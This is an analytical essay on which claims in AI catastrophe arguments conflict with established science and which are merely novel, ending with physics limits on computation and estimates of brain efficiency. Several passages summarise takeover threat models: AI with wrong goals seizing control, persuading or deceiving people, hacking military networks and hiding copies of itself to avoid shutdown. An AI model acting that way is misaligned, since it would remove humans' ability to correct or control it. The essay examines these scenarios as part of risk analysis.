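# Which claims in AI catastrophe arguments conflict with established science and which are merely novel

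## The catastrophe argument and three ways a claim can be doubtful

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating, planning or proving theorems. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some researchers have worried that such machines could become too capable for people to control. Researchers now call the worst outcomes AI catastrophe or existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning that AI systems kill most of humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. Other researchers think the idea is science fiction.

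*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) sets out the standard argument before listing the gaps in it. The argument is roughly that people will build AI systems that outperform humans, and will build many of them to pursue goals, because a machine that can work out how to achieve an objective is worth money. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a machine the goals its makers intend, and many goals are easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can interfere. So a system with the wrong goal has a reason to take control away from people. If it is much more capable than they are, it will succeed, either quickly, through a leap in ability or technology, or slowly, by gathering money and influence.

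Five claims in this argument attract most of the disbelief:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than people.
2. They will pursue goals.
3. Their abilities could grow very fast.
4. They could persuade people better than people can.
5. They could take physical control of the things people depend on.

The argument also depends on the goals being bad, which Grace doubts at length. But that dispute is about how well training can shape a machine's goals. If a machine has goals at all, no scientific law rules out bad ones.

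### What "absurd" can mean

A common reply to the five claims is that they sound absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, examines this reaction in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. His examples of things that strike people as improbable are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and the dead coming back to life. An egg unscrambling itself would defy thermodynamics, but a pump can make water flow upward. The feeling of absurdity may be the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a claim conflicts with established science. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans and therefore declines to think about evolution any further.

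Calling a claim doubtful can mean at least three things. The claim may *conflict with established science*, so that it cannot be true as stated if some well-confirmed law, finding or proved theorem is true and applies to the case. It may have *no known mechanism*, which means that nothing established rules it out, but nobody can describe step by step how it would happen. Or it may have *no precedent*, which means that the whole process has never happened, although people understand its parts or have already seen them at work.

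The perpetual motion machine is the clearest example of a claim that conflicts with established science. Invention & Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion* describes it as a closed system that generates more energy than it consumes. Suppose an inventor offers a sealed wheel that takes in 100 joules a minute and delivers 110. Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed, so the extra 10 joules have no source, whatever the design. An engine that turned all the heat it drew from the sea into work, without releasing waste heat somewhere colder, would obey the first law but break the second. According to Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion Machines*, all such proposals over the four hundred years to 1968 violated one law or the other.

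A claim conflicts with a law only if the law applies to the case. A garden lamp with a solar panel runs for years without fuel because sunlight powers it. Anyone who dismissed it as perpetual motion would be applying the law to the lamp alone and leaving out the sunlight.

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, the theory that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He had a good deal of evidence, including coastlines that fitted together, fossils of the same species on both sides of the Atlantic, and remains of tropical plants in Antarctica, but he had no mechanism to explain the movement. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, he tentatively suggested the centrifugal force of the Earth's rotation and tides that the Sun and Moon raise in the solid Earth, but realized that neither was adequate.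 In 1929 he wrote, "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared."

Drawing on archives on three continents, the historian Naomi Oreskes concluded in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that American geologists rejected the theory because it seemed to conflict with their standards of practice. Her evidence is better than that for the popular account, which says geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. In *Continental Drift*, she calls that explanation false. Geologists had a lively debate about mechanisms, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed roughly the modern answer, that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock of the mantle, which carry the continents along.

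One of the conflicts she describes shows how sorting claims into classes can go wrong. Geologists knew that mountains float on denser material below, and they had two models of how, one in which the crust varies in density and one in which it varies in thickness. Two American surveyors used the density model to predict measurements across the United States with great precision. Their colleagues first took this as proof that the crust floats, and later as proof of the density model in particular. Continental drift would have squeezed and thickened the crust, which did not fit that model, so they rejected drift. Drift did conflict with the density model, but the evidence had never favored that model over the other.

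Powered flight had no precedent in 1900, but birds flew, Otto Lilienthal had repeatedly glided down hillsides in Germany, and engines were getting lighter. The Wright brothers combined a glider with a light engine and flew it in December 1903. The fission bomb was in the same position in the spring of 1940. Physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and that the split released energy and more neutrons, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had just estimated that a small lump of the rare isotope uranium-235 would explode. Nobody had yet started a nuclear chain reaction. The fact that no such bomb had ever existed was little evidence about whether one would exist by 1945.

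### Hume and the prince who had never seen ice

The distinction between claims that contradict what we know and claims that are merely new is old. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when a reasonable person should believe a report of something astonishing. He defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature and held that uniform experience counts against every miracle. His example is a dead man coming to life, which nobody has observed in any age or country.

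Hume also gives the example of an Indian prince who has only known a hot climate and refuses to believe what he hears about frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly and was entitled to very strong testimony before believing it. But he distinguished frost from the resurrection. For the prince, the facts about frost were "not contrary to his experience", only "not conformable to it". Hume explains in a footnote that the people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be positive about what it does there.

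Hume added the prince in the 1750 edition, after critics had been pressing the problem, according to the philosopher of science John Earman's 2000 book on Hume's argument. John Locke had already raised the same problem with a story about a king of Siam. Earman thinks the addition does not solve it, because water turning solid is no less contrary to the prince's experience than a dead man reviving. Appealing to the experience of all mankind does not help, because our species probably arose in Africa, and at some stage no human had seen ice. Nor does it help much to say that cold is a new circumstance. Every situation differs from others in some respect, somebody has to find out which differences matter, and the prince had no way of knowing that temperature was one of them.

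He is right that Hume's wording draws no sharp line. If uniform experience makes an exception impossible, nobody could ever learn of one, and physicists who watch for proton decay, which no one has verified, are searching in vain. If uniform experience only makes an exception very improbable, a miracle differs from a marvel only in degree. Millican (2025) sees the same danger in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, because the prince's case suggests that Hume's argument might stop people from ever accepting testimony of surprising new phenomena. Millican adds that Hume does not ask whether our understanding of the laws of nature might be inadequate, as the prince's was.

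Hume's example still supports the narrower point that a lack of observations under new conditions is weaker evidence against a claim than many contrary observations under the same conditions. The prince had never seen water fail to freeze in the cold, but that gave him no reason to believe the story, and Hume never suggested that novel claims need no evidence. Hume was also writing about witnesses to past events. Nobody has witnessed the future, so his advice about testimony applies to predictions only by analogy.

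Asking whether a claim conflicts with laws and theorems, rather than with raw experience, avoids much of Earman's objection. Earman himself notes that a well-formulated law specifies the circumstances it covers. The first law of thermodynamics covers sealed wheels that nobody has built yet. The prince had no such law about water, only long experience of seeing it as a liquid. A law could still be wrong, but the chance of that is tiny for the conservation of energy and much larger for a generalization in psychology.

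A similar confusion surrounds the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and people have since used the maxim against scientific anomalies and even well-supported hypotheses. Deming would reserve the word for claims that a massive body of evidence directly contradicts, a definition he credits to Hume. That attribution is slightly inaccurate, since Hume's footnote calls freezing extraordinary but not miraculous. The advice is still sound if it is read as applying to what Hume called miracles.

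### Claims change class

Scientists had reason to doubt perpetual motion before it conflicted with a known law. *From the Heat phenomena* recounts that the French Academy of Sciences stopped considering designs for it in 1775, long before physicists had the law of energy conservation. The academicians had a long run of failures to go on, but no general law to explain them. A century later, the same refusal was based on thermodynamics.

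The claim that an atomic bomb was possible became less doubtful as physics advanced. In 1930 physicists knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy but had no idea how to release it in bulk, so the claim had no known mechanism. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery of fission in December 1938 opened the way to one. By 1940 the claim lacked only a precedent, which the first test provided in July 1945. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) makes the general point that fire, superconductivity and fission chain reactions would all have seemed miraculous before anyone discovered them. These examples are limited evidence for other novel claims, because people remember the wonders that turned out to be real more readily than failures such as four centuries of perpetual motion designs.

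Continental drift shows that a claim can become established before it is fully explained. By 1966, magnetic stripes in the rock of the ocean floor had confirmed that the floor was spreading. Some thirty years later, *Historical perspective*, a short history from the US Geological Survey, still listed the nature of the driving forces as a chief open question. Similarly, Hume said that if every author in every language reported eight days of darkness over the whole earth in 1600, philosophers should accept the fact and look for its cause.

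How a claim is classified also depends on whose knowledge is used. Ice was unprecedented to the prince but would not have been to a Russian. It makes sense to judge the five AI claims against what science as a whole has established by the end of 2026, rather than what a particular critic or enthusiast knows.

Whether a claim conflicts with established science also depends on how strongly it is stated. Wegener suggested that the continents plowed through the ocean floor. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys replied that a large mass of solid rock could not do so without breaking up, and USGS says he was correct. Wegener's specific claim therefore conflicted with physics, but the broader claim that continents move only lacked a mechanism. The broader claim was true, and in the modern theory continents ride on moving plates.

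Claims about AI split in the same way. Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, says that even a superintelligence will not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or violate the laws of physics, and probably will not solve certain problems in computing. The claim that a machine could do *anything* therefore conflicts with established science. Refuting it does not refute the separate claim that a machine could beat the best human teams at most of the work that matters for power.

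### Some basic terms

Checking claims like these against physics and mathematics requires some vocabulary. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a million is three orders of magnitude more than a thousand. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs nearly 10²⁰ FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days.

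A *Turing machine* is Alan Turing's 1936 idealization of a computer. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. With enough time and tape, it can compute anything that any computer yet built can. This makes it possible to prove things about all computers at once. For example, Turing showed that no program can correctly forecast whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a forecaster existed, a programmer could write a second program that gives its own code to the forecaster and does the opposite of the forecast, looping forever if the forecast is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The forecast would be wrong, so the forecaster cannot exist.

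That result, the unsolvability of the *halting problem*, is a *theorem*, which means it has a proof and holds wherever its assumptions do. A *conjecture* is a mathematical statement that experts widely believe but nobody has proved. Some conjectures turn out to be false. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power, and in 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Nielsen's list includes both the theorem that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem and the conjecture that no fast method exists for a large family of hard search problems. A claim that contradicts only a conjecture disagrees with most experts, but it doesn't conflict with established science.

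Most current AI systems are *neural networks*. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, which start out more or less random. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Grace points out that image generators almost never draw a face without a nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Engineers can describe exactly how they produced such an ability and still be unable to say how the network performs it, so someone who asks for a "mechanism" in these systems may be asking for either explanation.

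The audit first states each of the five claims in the weakest form that still supports the conclusion that catastrophe is a serious risk. It then checks the claims against physics, logic, neuroscience, complexity theory and psychology, before examining goals, rapid growth, persuasion and physical takeover one at a time. Finally, it considers what follows if no law of physics forbids a claim, and how much each kind of doubt should lower the probability of catastrophe.

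## Stating each claim at the strength the argument needs

The claim that machines can become more intelligent than people could mean that they will outdo the best human experts, outdo whole governments and companies, or be able to solve any problem. Chess programs have outplayed the best human experts since the 1990s, while the claim that machines could solve any problem conflicts with proved theorems. An auditor who doesn't specify which meaning they are judging can therefore reach almost any verdict.

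The first step of the audit is therefore to write a weak, a middle and an extreme version of each claim, and find the weakest version from which the conclusion still follows. The strength of that version is the claim's *needed strength*. The conclusion here is that catastrophe is a serious risk, not a certainty, so fairly modest premises can support it.

### Words that change meaning between premises

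Grace's outline of the basic argument is useful for this because she writes each premise as a conditional:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it.

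The first gap she lists concerns the word "goal-directed". The commercial case for goal-directed machines requires only that they can carry out an objective, but the claim that most goals would be disastrous relies on the stronger assumption that the machines are *utility maximizers*. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and a utility maximizer always takes the action it expects to score highest. For many utility functions, the maximizer would try to control every resource in the universe, because almost any resource could raise the score a little.

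A machine can reliably bring about a result without being a utility maximizer. Grace imagines one built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which together tidy a house. It would not look for strange new routes to a tidy house, and it would have no reason to make itself more single-minded. She also imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable roughly as an employee would, with plans and forecasts but no secret technology for manipulating everybody's brains. Demand for machines like these is not evidence that companies will build utility maximizers.

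It may be possible to fill the gap. No physical system, including a person, maximizes utility exactly, because doing so is intractable, but Grace thinks people already come close enough to be alarming. The argument therefore needs a system somewhere between the tidying machine and the perfect maximizer. Exactly where is an empirical question that her outline leaves open.

The meaning of "superhuman" shifts in a similar way. Grace defines it as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but the last premise requires systems that can overpower humanity. She notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Expecting a machine slightly smarter than von Neumann to invent better weapons alone means expecting one mind to match the output of a hundred thousand people.

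### The five claims at three strengths

| Claim | Weak | Middle | Extreme | Needed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Matches or beats the best experts at most cognitive work | Beats humanity's best institutions at most cognitive work that matters for power | Solves any problem | Weak with a huge number of copies, otherwise middle |
| Goals | Completes tasks that people set | Steers toward an outcome for months or years, around obstacles that include people | Maximizes a utility function perfectly | Middle |
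| Rapid growth | Improves faster than laws and safeguards adapt | Goes from expert level to far beyond it within a few years | Goes from one person's ability to a civilization's in days or hours | Weak |
| Persuasion | Wins over or deceives enough people in useful positions | Beats the best human persuaders with most audiences | Makes anyone do anything | Weak |
| Physical control | Commands enough existing equipment and human helpers to do catastrophic harm | Runs power plants, mines and factories without people | Rearranges matter at will | Weak for mass killing, middle for lasting control |

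The entry for intelligence follows Holden Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that "merely human-level" AI could be enough to defeat humanity if it quickly came to rival human civilization in population and resources. He compares this to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. In his key sentence, quoted in *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, he sets three conditions: human-like skills, an aim of disempowering humanity, and a population roughly as large as ours or larger.

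Karnofsky assumes less intelligent systems, but his argument requires enormous numbers of them and a shared hostile aim. A million expert-level systems that only complete the tasks people set them would not be trying to take over. How strong each claim must be therefore depends on the others, and if every claim is weakened, together they can fail to support the conclusion.

To win a contest, a machine also only has to be better than its opponent. This matters because, as Grace observes, some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. No machine will beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and perhaps none will forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

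The extreme version of rapid growth is often called "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written by a critic of the idea, describes it as a leap from the capability of a single human to that of human civilization within days or hours. Foom would make catastrophe more likely, but the argument doesn't require it, since Grace's outline includes a slow route to power. The argument does require AI to improve faster than the safeguards, because otherwise people could correct each system before building a stronger one.

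The argument needs only a weak claim about persuasion, because a machine, like a confidence trickster, would not need to fool everybody, and it might be able to pay for some of the help it needs. How much physical control the argument requires depends on the catastrophe. A machine could kill a great many people with equipment that already exists, but if it killed the people who run the power grid, it would soon lose its own electricity.

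Some skeptics accept a weak version of the claim when it is separated from the stronger ones. Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) objects to the focus on "intelligence" and "consciousness" in discussions of AI risk, but agrees with "the alarmists" that we should worry about deploying technology that people cannot fully predict and that could have very bad consequences.

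### Two opposite errors

Critics often refute only the extreme version of a claim. The technology writer Kevin Kelly published a 2017 essay in WIRED as *The AI Cargo Cult* and on his own site as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues against measuring intelligence on a single scale, and he also attacks the belief that intelligence can expand without limit. He reasons that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so reason is presumably finite too. He adds that even a "near-infinite" intelligence could not cure cancer by thinking alone, because somebody would still have to run the experiments.

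Both points are reasonable, but neither refutes the version of the claim that the argument needs. Speed is finite, yet light travels more than twenty million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, grants that no intelligence can be infinite but answers that a machine does not need infinite intelligence to be a major threat. Kelly's better question, asked in passing, is why the limit could not be at or just above the human level. If it were, the version the argument needs would be false, but he offers no evidence that it is and only complains that the other side has none.

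Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, objects in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that arguments about much-smarter-than-human machines usually assume "godlike computational powers up front". He replies that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. This is a good answer to arguments that assume such powers, but Adams himself writes that humanity faces the same hard problems and still built hydrogen bombs.

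Proponents make the opposite error when they defend a weak version of a claim and then rely on an extreme one. For example, they may cite programs that beat experts to show that superhuman AI is plausible, then describe a machine that foresees every countermeasure to explain why people couldn't switch it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this when it discusses the objection that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. It adopts Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It then infers that such a machine would probably find resources without human help, hack into military networks, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down.

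The inference is fair for a machine that fits the definition, but a machine only somewhat better than the best experts might be caught hiding its first copy. Anyone who believes in superhuman AI because of the weak version needs a further argument to support Bostrom's version.

*The Problem*, a statement of the case for extreme danger, predicts AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Its stated reason, which readers can assess, is that computers have usually gone far beyond people soon after automating a task, as they did in board games and protein structure prediction. It is debatable whether a pattern from separate tasks carries over to all of them together.

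### What the critics allege

Writing out an objection premise by premise shows whether it includes any claim of a conflict with science. Swoboda and colleagues did this for the three objections they consider most popular in the media. The first is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now, which could be true even if the risk is large. The second is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so society can work on those and has little need to study takeover scenarios, which is a claim about where to spend resources. The third is that, even granting that superintelligence might emerge with goals that conflict with human values, people will step in at some checkpoint, for example by refusing to build it or by switching it off.

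Swoboda and colleagues find all three arguments unconvincing. More importantly for the audit, none of the three involves a claim that something is scientifically impossible. If all three were right, there would be less reason to worry, but the five claims would still be compatible with physics and psychology.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger set of arguments. They used language models to extract the premises behind views on AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in pairs. Of the disagreements that did not derive from another, 40 percent were about cause and effect and 26 percent were forecasts. Only 19 percent were about present or past facts, although facts made up 39 percent of the premises. The sample is limited to guests on one show, and the method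 does not test whether anyone is right. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

The optimists' arguments on existential risk fall into 38 groups. About four rely on a physical or computational limit, such as Earth having too little energy and material for a runaway AI. The most common argument is that nobody can see a credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim that a mechanism is missing.

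The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closer to alleging a conflict. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his view, arguments for existential risk are religious speculation rather than science because they lack testable hypotheses. On their reading, he also considers the arguments self-contradictory, because they require a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that bugs or blind rule-following would derail it.

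A critic cannot consistently say that a claim is unfalsifiable and that it conflicts with established science, because a conflict with a well-confirmed finding would falsify it. The charge of unfalsifiability also fits some versions of the catastrophe argument better than others. Researchers can measure whether a program persuades people better than people do, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against the existence of a machine that hides all evidence of itself.

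Andreessen's charge of contradiction, if correct, would show a conflict with logic. But the charge holds only if great ability guarantees that a machine will do what its makers meant. A skilled swindler understands what his victims want and cheats them anyway, so understanding what people want doesn't guarantee doing it.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, is the only speaker in the published comparisons who invokes perpetual motion. He argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine, but he names no law that permanent control would break. His premises are that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that checks on a program that rewrites itself can never reach certainty. The first premise shows only a lack of precedent, and the second rules out a guarantee of safety but not safety itself.

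### Four questions for a charge of conflict

When someone does allege that a claim conflicts with science, four questions test the charge:

1. Which law or theorem does the claim break?
2. Has anyone proved the theorem, or confirmed the law well?
3. Do its assumptions fit the case?
4. Would the same reasoning rule out something that already exists, such as the human brain?

Many objections fail because they name no scientific law that the claim would break. *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, from The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who doubts that computers will make themselves smarter. He bases his doubt on the observation that no person with an IQ of 160 has so far raised someone else's from 70 to 100, not on a law that rules it out.

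François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, does name a theorem. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argues that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out "general" intelligence. Under this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. The theorem has been proved, so his argument gets past the first two questions.

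Suppose a program sees two symbols, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a third. There are eight possible sequences. If the program always guesses that the third symbol will repeat the second, it is right for four of them (000, 100, 011 and 111). If it always guesses the opposite, it is right for the other four. Every other rule also gets four right, the same as tossing a coin would on average.

A person who had to guess the third symbol would also score four out of eight, and across all possible problems people do no better than chance. If the theorem ruled out a machine with broad, useful intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too. Humans have eradicated smallpox and walked on the moon, so the theorem can't show that such a machine is impossible.

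The mistake is in assuming, as the theorem does, that every possible problem counts equally. In the real world, some problems are more common than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each turn up 40 percent of the time and the other six sequences share the remaining 20 percent. The rule "repeat the second symbol" then predicts the third correctly about 87 percent of the time. Chollet's conclusion that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems may still be correct, but the catastrophe argument needs only a claim about the problems that matter for power.

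The same test applies to the argument for catastrophe. Grace rewrites her outline with "corporations" in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society wants, and they can do far more than any individual. The same reasoning implies that they will soon take control of the future, yet few people consider them an existential threat. A proponent can reply that corporations consist of people, or that they are not smart or coherent enough, but Grace says the proponent then has to include those differences in the argument. Her substitution shows that the argument is missing a premise, but not that its conclusion is false.

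A working brain shows that a physical object can reason and plan, but not that anything could reason or plan much better than a brain does, because no example of such a thing exists. How much improvement over the brain is possible depends partly on what physics allows a computer to do.

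## Testing against physics: the limits of computation and the efficiency of brains

Physics limits computers in two main ways. A computer must give off heat when it discards information, and it cannot change state faster than its energy allows. Skeptics mostly appeal to the first limit, because some researchers think the brain is close to it. If so, machines may have little room to outperform the brain on the same power.

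### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing information must produce. Imagine a box containing a single gas molecule, with a removable partition down the middle. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push a piston from the right end to the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing the piston takes work, and that energy ends up in the surroundings as heat.

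No method of erasure can avoid releasing some heat. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in. Before the erasure the molecule could be in either half of the box, and afterward it can be in only one, so the box has lost entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the box loses. They gain it by absorbing heat. The minimum heat for one bit, called the Landauer limit, is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

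At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If all that energy went into erasing bits at this minimum, the brain could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The calculation appears in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Twenty watts overstates the energy available for signaling, since perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep.

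Most physicists accept the principle, and experiments since 2012 support it. However, the physicist David Wolpert points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the formula covers only a simple case. Applying it to something as messy as a brain therefore gives a rough figure.

The limit also applies only to erasing information. An ordinary adding circuit takes in 58 and 23, puts out 81 and discards the inputs, which can't be recovered from the 81 alone because 80 and 1 give the same sum. If the computer keeps the 58, it can get the 23 back by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps like this one. The leftover numbers pile up, but Charles Bennett of IBM found that the machine can clear them by copying out its answer and then running the whole calculation backward. This takes some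 extra time and memory, but not a prohibitive amount.

The Landauer limit caps how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, but not how much it can calculate. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could exploit this only if its hardware wasted almost no energy in other ways, and such hardware tends to waste more the faster it runs. Michael Frank, one of the few specialists in reversible computing, has said the engineering would make today's best devices look like chiseled stone tablets. A large, fast reversible computer would be unprecedented, but it would not conflict with physics.

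### Limits on speed

The second kind of limit comes from quantum mechanics. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least *h*/(4*E*) to move into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Planck's constant, *h*, is 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so a system with an average energy of one joule can make at most about 6 × 10³³ such changes a second. Hans Bremermann had derived a similar bound less rigorously in 1962 by combining *E* = *mc*² with the uncertainty principle. His limit is on the order of 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer.

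In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how much computation the laws of physics would allow an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy. At the limit of 6 × 10³³ operations a second per joule, the laptop could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd calculated that it could store about 10³¹ bits. But it would have to turn its whole mass into energy to reach that speed, and Lloyd remarks that its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

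Nobody will build that laptop, but the bound shows that a claim of *unlimited* computing power conflicts with physics. It doesn't rule out any weaker claim, since the highest serious estimates of the brain's computing power are about thirty orders of magnitude below the bound.

### How much computing a brain does

Estimates for the brain usually give the number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating this number.

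| Method | How it works | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Count the signals | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, with 1 to 100 FLOP per signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina | Cost of imitating the retina, multiplied by how much bigger the brain is | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | Cost of recognizing images, divided by the share of the brain that does it | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
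| Use the energy limit | 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, at 8 bits per FLOP | at most about 10²¹ |

A synapse is a junction where one neuron (nerve cell) passes a signal to another. The count in the first row excludes the computation that determines when each neuron fires, but including it keeps the total in about the same range.

The visual cortex estimate shows how much guesswork goes into these figures. An image-recognition network needed about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognize about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In the middle version of the estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully human-level recognition would take a hundred times more, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He says he made up both assumptions. The retina estimates vary even more, because older ones cover only edge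 and motion detection, while newer ones use large neural networks to predict the exact signals the retina sends.

He also discusses, more briefly, a method based on how fast the brain moves information. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The signal count could be too low. A computer that had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a signal arrives, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But a test on a chip suggests the count could also be far too high. Someone who didn't understand Nvidia's V100 chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per clock tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its actual performance of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

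The energy limit needs an extra assumption, even though it rests on thermodynamics and looks like the most solid row of the table. It bounds how many bits the brain erases, but Carlsmith points out that Landauer's principle doesn't determine how many FLOP it takes to replace one erasure. Several of the experts he consulted expected it to take less than one, but that is a judgment about how brains probably work, and some of the others disagreed.

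### Are brains near the limit?

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reported that the brain reaches 79 percent of the energy efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. They simulated idealized balls of neurons, from a handful of cells up to 15,600, and found that these settle into long repeating patterns of electrical activity. They estimated how much information such patterns could hold and process, then scaled the result up to 86 billion neurons, which gave a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. They put the minimum power for that much processing at 2.37 watts and the power the brain actually uses for computing and communication at about 3 watts, which gives the 79 percent figure.

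William Levy and Victoria Calvert reached a very different answer in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They separated the energy that the human cortex uses for computing, which they estimated at 0.1 watts, from the 3.5 watts it uses to send signals over longer distances. Even counting only the energy used for computing, they found that a neuron falls short of the best possible efficiency by a factor of about 10⁸.

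The two papers' results differ because they count different things as a bit. Ma and Guo treat each new pattern of activity as erasing the one before it. Their 2.37 watts is exactly the minimum power needed at body temperature to erase 128 bits, the length of two high-precision numbers, for each of their 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Levy and Calvert instead counted the information that a neuron extracts from its inputs and expresses in the timing of its pulses. If the cortex computes on 0.1 watts and uses 10⁸ times the minimum energy, as they estimate, it processes only about 3 × 10¹¹ of these bits a second. The two counts differ by a factor of more than a billion.

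Levy and Calvert's count is the better guide to how efficiently the brain does useful work. The 79 percent figure depends on the highest number of operations that an untested model allows, and nobody has measured the brain performing them. If the brain does the work of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central guess, the same arithmetic gives an efficiency of about 0.01 percent. Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference, but they also treat its closeness to the brain's measured power use of 3 watts as support for the model. That support is weak because the limit is adjustable.

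Other results follow the same pattern. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the cortex at the Landauer limit, with over 10²¹ operations a second, by counting each switching event in a single ion channel as a logical operation. Ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, and a single pulse requires a great many of them. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 percent of the energy use they examined to communication, and found that one aspect of the remaining computation was close to the limit. Levy was also first author of the paper that found a gap of 10⁸.

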